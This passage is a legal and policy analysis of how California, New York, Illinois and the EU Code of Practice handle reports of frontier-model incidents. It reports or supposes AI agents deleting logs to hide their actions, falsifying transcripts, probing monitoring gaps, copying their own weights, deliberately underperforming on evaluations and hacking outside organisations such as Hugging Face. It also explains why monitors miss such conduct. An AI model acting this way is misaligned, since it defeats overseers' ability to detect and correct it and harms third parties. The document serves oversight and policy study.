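The legislature and the public can expect to see an annual summary. Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous summary. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of reports that state agencies must submit, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The entry has a column for a link to each year's report, so the public will probably be able to read it.

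New York's first summary is due from 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. Both must also include any recommended changes to the law and other information that officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. The company in the March example would file its reports within 15 days, but the incident would not appear in a California or New York summary until about ten months after its discovery, and in Illinois it could take 22 months.

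The number of reports California had received was still not public in August 2026. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had come through the portal. Snow answered that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold, but he gave no number. He had said earlier that the summer's incidents came to light through voluntary disclosure rather than a reporting obligation, which suggests that the companies had not filed reports about them. Legislators could ask again at the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*, scheduled for 27 October.

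If the first summary records no incidents, readers will learn very little about how often models deceive their developers. There may have been no deception, or developers may have missed it, or they may have noticed it and decided that the risk test excused them from reporting it. Suppose, for illustration, that developers discover and report one in ten qualifying incidents, each independently of the others. If ten such incidents happened in a year, the state would still have a 35 per cent chance of receiving no reports. If only one happened, the chance would be 90 per cent. An empty summary would therefore be less than three times as likely with one incident as with ten, which makes it weak evidence that incidents are rare, and it would be weaker still if companies reported a smaller share.

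If a summary covers only one incident, the information cannot be aggregated and is hard to anonymise. Only a few companies train frontier models, and New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have registered with them. A well-informed reader might be able to identify the company from a month, a category and a mention of internal use, especially if the press had reported the incident. Cal OES might respond by publishing only the number of incidents.

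Even a bare number could be informative. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, and an AI incident that killed or injured people would probably become public anyway. If the summary counted one incident in a year with no known injuries, the most likely explanation would be that a developer had reported deception by its model. The legislature would still not know which model was involved or what it had done.

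With five or ten incidents, Cal OES could divide the total by category and show how many involved internal use. It could also describe common methods of deception without identifying anyone. The act requires neither this detail nor figures on how many models developers monitored or how closely. Without those figures, a rise from two incidents to six could reflect worse behaviour, better monitoring or chance.

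The states' figures cannot be reliably added together, because one incident may be counted several times. In the March example, the company reports the same log deletions three times. Because the summaries are anonymised, a reader who saw one incident listed in each state could not tell whether they were the same incident. The states could prevent this by agreeing on a common reference number for each event, but their laws do not require them to.

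### Reporting under a federal standard instead

All three states allow a developer to replace state reporting with compliance under a federal standard. In California, Cal OES would first have to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and whose purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer would then declare to Cal OES its intent to follow that standard. From that point, meeting the standard would count as complying with the state's reporting rules, and failing to meet it would violate SB 53. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

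Because guidance documents are eligible, a developer could make voluntary federal advice legally binding on itself by choosing to follow it. Developers may have little to choose from at present. Snow told the August hearing that the federal government had not yet provided a nationwide framework for catastrophic AI risk, and in September Mission Local noted that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

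If Congress or a federal agency created a reporting system that defined incidents only as deaths, injuries and financial losses, it would omit the duty that makes the state laws unusual, which is to report deception before anyone has been harmed. Cal OES would have good grounds to refuse to designate such a rule, but the "substantially equivalent" standard leaves the decision to its judgement. That decision would be harder if the federal rule had a broader deception clause but a longer deadline.

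California could also stop receiving incident reports, because the federal standard "does not need to require" that developers report to the state. If every developer chose the federal route, Cal OES might have nothing to count in its annual summary, even in a year when federal officials had received many reports. New York's legislators prevented this by requiring developers to send the state copies of their federal incident reports at the same time. Illinois has no such rule, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a federal standard must also require independent audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's own, a condition the other two states lack. The Illinois option is also broader, because a developer could use it to satisfy the whole act, not only the duty to report incidents.

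## Incident reports and model reports under the European Code of Practice

A company that offers its most advanced models in the European Union may also have to submit two kinds of report to the AI Office. The AI Act requires a report after a serious incident, which it defines by the harm done. Providers that have signed the Code of Practice must also submit a Model Report, which details a model's abilities, tendencies and risks, before they release the model. If a model deceives its developer without causing such harm, the Act probably does not require an incident report, but the provider may have to describe the behaviour in the Model Report.

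### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Providers send these reports to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

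Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

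None of these results is defined by how the model behaved. A model can cause a serious incident by giving fatal medical advice without deceiving anyone, but months of lying to its developer don't count if they do no damage. For harm that has already happened, the European definition is broader than the American one, because a single death is enough even if nobody lost control of the model.

DLA Piper says the Act leaves many of the terms in this definition vague or undefined. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The draft expressly excludes the Article 55 duty, so model providers must rely mainly on the Code.

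### Contents and deadlines

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned that sentence of the Act into a procedure. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to look for incidents as well as report them. A signatory must review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report problems. It must also keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because the evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident.

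The initial report has seven items:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved;
- a description of the material showing the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or intends to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The final report adds a root cause analysis, which covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. It also covers related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission issued a form based on this list in November 2025.

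A report with these items would fill most of the gaps in a state report. But the Code's list, like California's, omits the date the company became aware of the incident, even though the deadlines run from that date.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights by the model itself | 5 days |
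| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The signatory needs only a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm, but the harm itself must have occurred. The Code also allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

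Suppose a company learns on 3 March 2027 that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack. Its initial report is due by 8 March. If it files on that day and the incident remains unresolved, it must send intermediate reports at least every four weeks, so the first two are due by 5 April and 3 May. If it resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July. The company has some control over the final deadline, because an incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures. It must keep its records for at least five years.

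Unlike a developer reporting to a state, a signatory must note any required information it does not yet have and supply it later.

### Deception without harm

The developer of the coding agent that deletes records of its own commands would probably not owe the AI Office an incident report. Nobody has died or fallen ill, no infrastructure has failed, and the deletions have not seriously damaged anyone's property. This holds however clearly the agent meant to hide what it had done. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* similarly describes unintended behaviour with no concrete consequence as having "no obvious reporting clock".

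A regulator might try to get around this by relying on the word "indirectly". If the deleted records hid a fault that later caused a death, the deception would be part of the chain of events and the company would have to describe it. But the duty would arise only after the death, too late for the report to serve as an early warning.

The reference to fundamental rights offers a better argument for requiring a report, because it doesn't require physical or financial damage. If the agent had read customers' private messages without authority and then deleted the evidence, the company might have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. If so, it would have to report the infringement, and the deletion would be a detail in that report. A regulator couldn't use this argument if an agent had hidden an unauthorised software repair.

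Unlike any of the state legislatures, Samwald and colleagues defined deception, describing it as behaviour that systematically produces "false beliefs in others", including behaviour that evades oversight. Their example is a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. The definition does not expressly require intent, and it covers deceiving users as well as developers, although "systematically" may exclude a single lie. It would settle several arguments about the American deception clause, but it does not affect whether an incident is reportable in Europe.

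The deletions might still count as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories do not have to report near misses separately, but they must consider them when assessing a model's risks. The final report on a serious incident must also mention any near misses that can reasonably be linked to it.

### A model that copies its own weights

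A signatory's duty to report is less clear if a model copies its own weights to an unmonitored server and nobody is hurt. The five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The Code defines this as the model itself or an unauthorised actor accessing or transferring the model's weights from secure storage. On a plain reading, the signatory must report the copy whether or not the model tried to hide it.

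Two other provisions support that reading. The Code treats items introduced by "including" as the minimum that a term covers, so copying the weights should always count as a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories also accept that they must interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A model that can move its weights beyond its developer's reach is highly relevant to that purpose.

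However, a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four results in Article 3(49), and the Act's definition prevails wherever the Act and the Code conflict. A provider could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the listed harms, such as an attack that destroys a hospital's records. The deadline would still shorten the time allowed for reporting such damage to property from 15 days to five.

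The provider probably has the stronger legal argument, since a voluntary code cannot easily widen a duty set by legislation. A cautious signatory would still file a report, because filing is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Code, and a company that wrongly withholds a report risks a fine. In California, by contrast, a developer would have nothing to report if its model openly copied its own weights without injuring anyone.

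### The Model Report

The Model Report is better suited to conveying information about deception because it covers what a model might do as well as the harm it has done. Signatories must submit it to the AI Office by the time they place a model on the market. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold.

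Every signatory must assess four specified systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Samwald and colleagues list deception among its possible causes, alongside misalignment, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. A signatory must therefore consider deception even if its model has not yet harmed anyone.

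The assessment covers what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). The capabilities include deceiving people, evading human oversight and recognising an evaluation. The listed propensities include using abilities harmfully (for example, to deceive), disregarding legal duties and "colluding" with other AI models. The item on collusion fits the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fairly well, though Samwald and colleagues wrote it a year earlier.

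The Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art and use methods that minimise the chance of the model deceiving its testers, but it prescribes no particular test for deception. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The company must give evaluators adequate access, which may include the model's written reasoning and a version of the model with few safeguards.

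A signatory's model report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks and explain how the company ran and scored each evaluation. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five samples are too few to reveal rare behaviour. If a model deceives its testers in one run out of 100, five random samples have only about a 5 per cent chance of including a deceptive run, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 300 samples. The Code partly compensates by also requiring companies to supply any record that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and by allowing the AI Office to request a larger random set. The AI Office should therefore learn of deception the company has noticed, but officials would have to request and search many more records to find deception the company has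 missed.

Under the Code, the AI Office thus receives evidence that the state incident reports leave out. If a model disables its monitor in a test designed to elicit this behaviour, California's evaluation exclusion keeps the episode out of an incident report. In Europe, a signatory must include the result in its Model Report if the result helps officials understand the risk of losing control. The AI Office can therefore learn that a model deceives in tests before it does so in ordinary use.

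The Model Report must also describe how the company has used the model internally to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must include information relevant to how well safeguards work. The Code gives the example of a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read, which would weaken monitors like those OpenAI uses to watch its agents.

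A signatory must submit a Model Report only for a model that it places on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it would not have needed to submit a report on it. The AI Office might have learned of such a model only from general remarks about future development in the report on a released model.

### When a Model Report must change

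A signatory must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Examples include a material change in the model's propensities, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and signs that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

Suppose a company told the AI Office in its model report that its coding agent was safe because its monitors would catch misbehaviour. If an engineer then accidentally discovers that the agent has been secretly deleting logs for months, that justification is much weaker, and the company should update the report. If the company had instead assumed in the report that the agent might delete logs, and relied on protected backups, it could reasonably decide that little had changed.

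Pessimistic expectations can also excuse a company from reporting under the deception clause, but this matters less in Europe because the AI Office would already have the pessimistic assessment, whereas a Californian official might have nothing.

The Code gives a company a "reasonable amount of time" to update its model report and five business days after internal approval to send the update to the AI Office. A company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is similar to a model already judged safe. If a company discovered deception the day after a routine update and judged it immaterial, the AI Office might not read about it for six months.

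An incident involving an unreleased model can also require an update to the report on a similar released model. The two models in the Hugging Face attack were comparable in scale, so the breach gave OpenAI a plausible reason to update its report on the released one, GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of its obligations for the research model.

### Signatories and other providers

Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. The Next Web notes that OpenAI signed it in full. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, also included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on incidents and Model Reports. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty.

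Companies that have not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may demonstrate compliance through other appropriate methods. They do not have to use the Code's form of Model Report or meet its five-day deadline, but they must be able to justify what they do instead. If a non-signatory waited three weeks to report a serious incident, the dispute would be about whether the delay was "undue" under Article 55.

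Samwald and colleagues wrote into the Code's objectives that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so signing it does not prove compliance either.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released from that date, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that older models have until 2027 to comply.

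The Commission can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also restrict sales of a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. According to The Next Web, the Commission can also fine providers that supply incomplete information or refuse to take corrective measures.

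The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are insufficient. The capacity of its AI Office is uncertain. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the organisation Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

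The AI Omnibus, which later amended the Act, did not change these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not affect the start of enforcement in August 2026.

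### What companies reported in 2026

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. If the breach was a serious incident, the Code's five-day reporting period started on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, and ended on 25 July, eight days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

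Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably fell outside the reporting duty because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had not released the model he was discussing. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* in effect counters that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in Europe, also took part. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the breach was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be.

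If the reporting duty applied only because a released model was involved, it depended on a small part of the attack, since most of the agents ran on the research model. The same break-in might have been exempt if OpenAI had tested only the research model. Regulators could counter by citing the Code, whose signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But the exemption is in the Act, and the Code cannot remove it. SB 53 is clearer on this point because it covers unreleased models.

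News outlets disagree on whether OpenAI filed an incident report about the German website. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed one but would not say when. Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the episode. Both outlets mention a Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so they may have understood the same remarks differently. If OpenAI did file, it may have gone beyond what the Act required, because nobody has shown that the posts caused serious harm.

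Euractiv also reported on a third incident. Independent researchers had found that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploits. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv took this as a sign that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly, a reading for which the text of the Act gives considerable support.

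The Commission also looked beyond the incidents that companies reported. On 31 July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) quoted senior officials saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) recounts that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It is unclear whether Anthropic had also filed an incident report.

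Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not name the companies. These requests cover much more than a single incident, and the answers could show whether a developer can detect deception. Cal OES has no comparable express power to demand answers. But the research exemption could limit what the AI Office can require of companies for tests on unreleased models.

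### What the public receives

The Code does not require anyone to publish incident reports. Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information that the AI Office receives. In 2026 the public learned from spokespeople and journalists whether OpenAI had filed reports, but not what the reports contained. Article 78 allows some sharing with governments outside the EU. Arnold and Llerena suggest that American authorities could benefit from this if they have a confidentiality agreement with the Commission and member states.

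Signatories must publish a summary of each Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment in general terms, and signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. A signatory could disclose that it had tested for deception and considered the risk acceptable without publishing the records readers would need to judge for themselves.

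### European and state triggers compared

The table assumes that every model is large enough for the laws to apply and that its provider has signed the Code.

| Event | State incident report | European incident report | Model Report, for released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent hides log deletions from its developer in ordinary use, without harm | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Update if it undermines the company's case for accepting the risk |
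| A model deceives its developer in a test designed to elicit deception | No | No, unless serious harm results | Include if relevant to systemic risk |
| A model openly copies its own weights, without harm | No | Disputed; within 5 days if reportable | Probably update |
| A model hacks another company without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone | No, unless the damage is catastrophic | Yes, if it causes a harm listed in the Act; otherwise disputed | Probably update |
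| A released model's faulty advice leads to one death | No, unless the developer had lost control of the model | Yes, within 10 days | Update if it undermines the company's case for accepting the risk |

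## What developers must disclose when no incident has occurred

A European Model Report is due whether or not an incident has occurred. SB 53 likewise requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model, and send Cal OES confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The evaluation exclusion does not apply to any of these documents. So if a model disables its monitor in a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and the test was part of a catastrophic risk assessment under the developer's framework, the developer must summarise the result when it releases the model.

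| Document | When it is due | Who can read it | What it could reveal about deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | At all times, with a review at least once a year | Anyone | How the company plans to test for deception and respond to it |
| Transparency report | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone | What the company's risk assessments found in that model |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES staff who need to know | How the company judges the risk from models it runs in-house, including unreleased ones |

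### The safety framework

California law requires a developer's framework to cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight, the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, and the review before release or extensive internal use. The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. The threshold provision covers only capabilities, so a developer can measure whether its model is able to evade monitoring without measuring how often it tries.

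OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, uses ability to deceive as one of the main measures of loss-of-control risk. A Tier 1 model deceives only in narrow situations where testers heavily prompt it to. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is evading human control.

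OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory" and gives no numerical threshold for reliability. Its agents' behaviour in July 2026 would have been hard to classify. They looked for gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, which resembles one of its examples of Tier 2 behaviour. But the falsified transcript entries METR found were small and obvious, which hardly counts as reliable evasion, so OpenAI could probably have defended either tier. It is also unclear whether the framework covered most of those agents, because it applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

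Both OpenAI and Anthropic now keep a voluntary safety policy alongside the statutory framework. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53. Anthropic's statutory framework covers sabotage by AI models and loss of control. Its separate Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

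Keeping two documents lets a company try stricter rules without risking a penalty each time it falls short, but may make its strictest promises unenforceable. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to halt development of any model with "Critical" hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its Frontier Governance Framework defines the highest tier of hacking ability in almost the same words but omits this promise, allowing development to continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable.

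Publication at least lets outsiders compare companies' commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

### Transparency reports and system cards

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model, but the basic version contains only facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their frameworks. A company below the revenue threshold could therefore release a frontier model without disclosing anything about deception. A model that never leaves the company needs no transparency report,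 and sharing it with outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as a release.

Developers may put this information in a system card, the technical document that laboratories commonly publish with a new model. Cards often contain far more than a summary, and the extra detail is voluntary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which accompanied a coding model in February, describes at length the safeguards against misuse of the model for hacking. Testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat an automated monitor. In one of their two campaigns they filed 279 reports, 132 of which exposed material that the monitor should have blocked. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 88.8 per cent of the model's risky responses, but only 24.1 per cent of the responses it flagged were risky.

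OpenAI's account of its internal monitoring for misalignment is much less detailed. For five months the company had been monitoring models that its staff used for coding, work that grew out of checking models' written reasoning for deception. It concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex had a "low propensity for misalignment" without giving the number of records it had checked, the share of misbehaviour the monitoring was likely to miss, or any examples. "Low" could mean one deceptive record in a thousand or one in a million. SB 53 requires only a summary of results, so a sentence like this might well satisfy it.

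The card nevertheless discloses a weakness in the monitoring, which was asynchronous and so examined a model's actions only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring was not good enough at preventing harm, or at stopping a model from subverting other safeguards, to meet the standard for a formal report on internal deployment risks. It is unclear whether the law required this admission. A summary without it could have been brief and accurate, but might have given readers too favourable an impression.

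Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a fuller kind of disclosure, Risk Reports, which assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits of training or releasing its models justify it. Anthropic publishes the reports with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them. Because the policy is voluntary, SB 53 would probably not prevent Anthropic from dropping the reports unless the framework it publishes under that law contains the same commitment.

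Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the redacted and full versions. But a developer writing a summary can often leave out an awkward detail without having to mark the omission.

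### The confidential summary of internal-use risk

Of the three disclosures, only the internal-use summary gives the state regular information about particular unreleased models. An earlier version of the bill required companies to publish assessments of internal use, but legislators later replaced this with a confidential summary to Cal OES. A developer can replace the three-month schedule with any other reasonable one by notifying Cal OES in writing, without needing the agency's approval.

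A good summary would explain that the coding agent deleted records of its own commands, why the monitoring missed it, and whether the discovery changed the company's estimate of catastrophic risk. Cal OES would then learn of the deletions even if the company decided they did not meet the risk test for an incident report. But the news could be three months old by then, and the act does not require a summary to include individual events, so officials might not hear about the deletions at all.

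The summary also depends on the developer having made an assessment. The statute refers to "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a developer that has made none since its last summary can argue that it has nothing to send. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes large developers as having to report "their assessment" on a recurring basis, which implies that there will always be one.

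The California Legislature did not define "internal use" either. The act's definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, so a company could argue that training and testing a model are development, not use. On that reading, OpenAI would not have had to include the risk from evaluations like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. The state could reply that a company running large numbers of agents on its own computers is using them in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the act is meant to inform officials about such risks.

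Cal OES can do little with the summaries it receives. The act requires it to review developers' incident reports but not their internal-use summaries. The act also expressly allows it to share incident reports and employee reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but this power does not extend to the summaries, and its annual public report covers only incidents. If the summaries showed a worrying trend across several companies, only a small group of officials might know. Secrecy may make companies franker, but that helps little if the officials who read the summaries have no clear authority to tell anyone else.

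### The incentive to assess less

As with monitoring, a developer that tests more thoroughly for deception is more likely to have bad news to disclose. For example, if two companies' models are equally prone to deceive and each test has an independent 20 per cent chance of revealing the problem, a company that runs ten tests has an 89 per cent chance of finding it, compared with 20 per cent for a company that runs one. The more careful company will probably have to publish an unfavourable result and its competitor a clean one, so a reader who sees only the results could easily conclude that the competitor's model is safer.

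SB 53 does not list tests that developers must run, so a company that avoids an assessment also avoids having to disclose it. Anthropic has since proposed a federal system that would require testing for a defined set of risks, including loss of control.

Supporters of the law can answer that a company must follow its own framework, so it cannot skip a test it has promised to run, even if the model is honest. Anthropic argues that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning such commitments as competition intensifies.

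This answer is fairly convincing for promises a company has already made. A company that weakens a promise must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so customers, journalists and its own staff can object. But the act does not stop a company from weakening the promise, and it may discourage companies from making precise promises, which are the easiest to enforce. During the 30 days, a company might also claim to be following a revised framework that nobody outside the company has seen. The better reading is that the published version remains binding until the company replaces it, because otherwise a company could rewrite its rules after breaking them.

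### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over how firmly a framework binds the developer that wrote it arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and announced that it was treating the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its own framework required at that level.

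The allegation relied on the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI had not yet released its Frontier Governance Framework. In the replies that Nolan quotes, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the Preparedness Framework but did not deny that it was binding.

The disputed passage is in a table that lists a risk and a set of safeguards for each level of capability. In the safeguards column for High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI called for protection "against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment", without any further condition. These safeguards are meant for a model that might deceive its developer, sabotage its work or hide what it can do. In the neighbouring column, however, OpenAI described the risk as arising when a model with this capability also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

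OpenAI argued that the condition in the risk column also applied to the safeguards. In the system card, it conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" but said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High capability occurred together with long-range autonomy. This is a reasonable reading of the table, since each safeguard is supposed to address the risk beside it. OpenAI had seen no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

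The wording still favours the Midas Project's interpretation. OpenAI did not mention long-range autonomy in the safeguards column, although elsewhere in the same framework it proposed a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked area. If the cybersecurity entry applied only to the same combination, it would add little to that separate rule. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier commentary on the April 2025 version, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability but added "probably".

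The two sides also disagreed about whether the evidence showed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this, so it relied on the judgement of internal experts and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work on a computer's command line. The Midas Project replied that these could not establish a lack of autonomy, since one of OpenAI's earlier, less advanced models had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

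The system card contains some evidence for the group's position. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks through tens of hours of analysis. This shows that the model can persist at a task, but not that it could plan and carry out an attack without direction.

If OpenAI's reading was wrong, the company would have struggled to show that it had complied, because it had admitted that its internal monitoring did not meet the standard for a safeguards report. The dispute therefore depends mainly on how one table is read. SB 53 does not specify who should get the benefit of the doubt when a framework is ambiguous. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and there is a good argument for doing the same here, since a developer could otherwise benefit from its own poor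 drafting. But a framework is not a contract, and a court might hesitate to penalize a developer for breaking an unclear rule.

The complaint has had no known legal outcome. The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. After the Hugging Face breach, the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). His question is fair for those models, but they were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, and their behaviour does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

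### System cards without loss-of-control tiers

By September the Midas Project had alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework set out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The group found that OpenAI had not assigned tiers in any of these categories when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for these models have no sections corresponding to the four categories.

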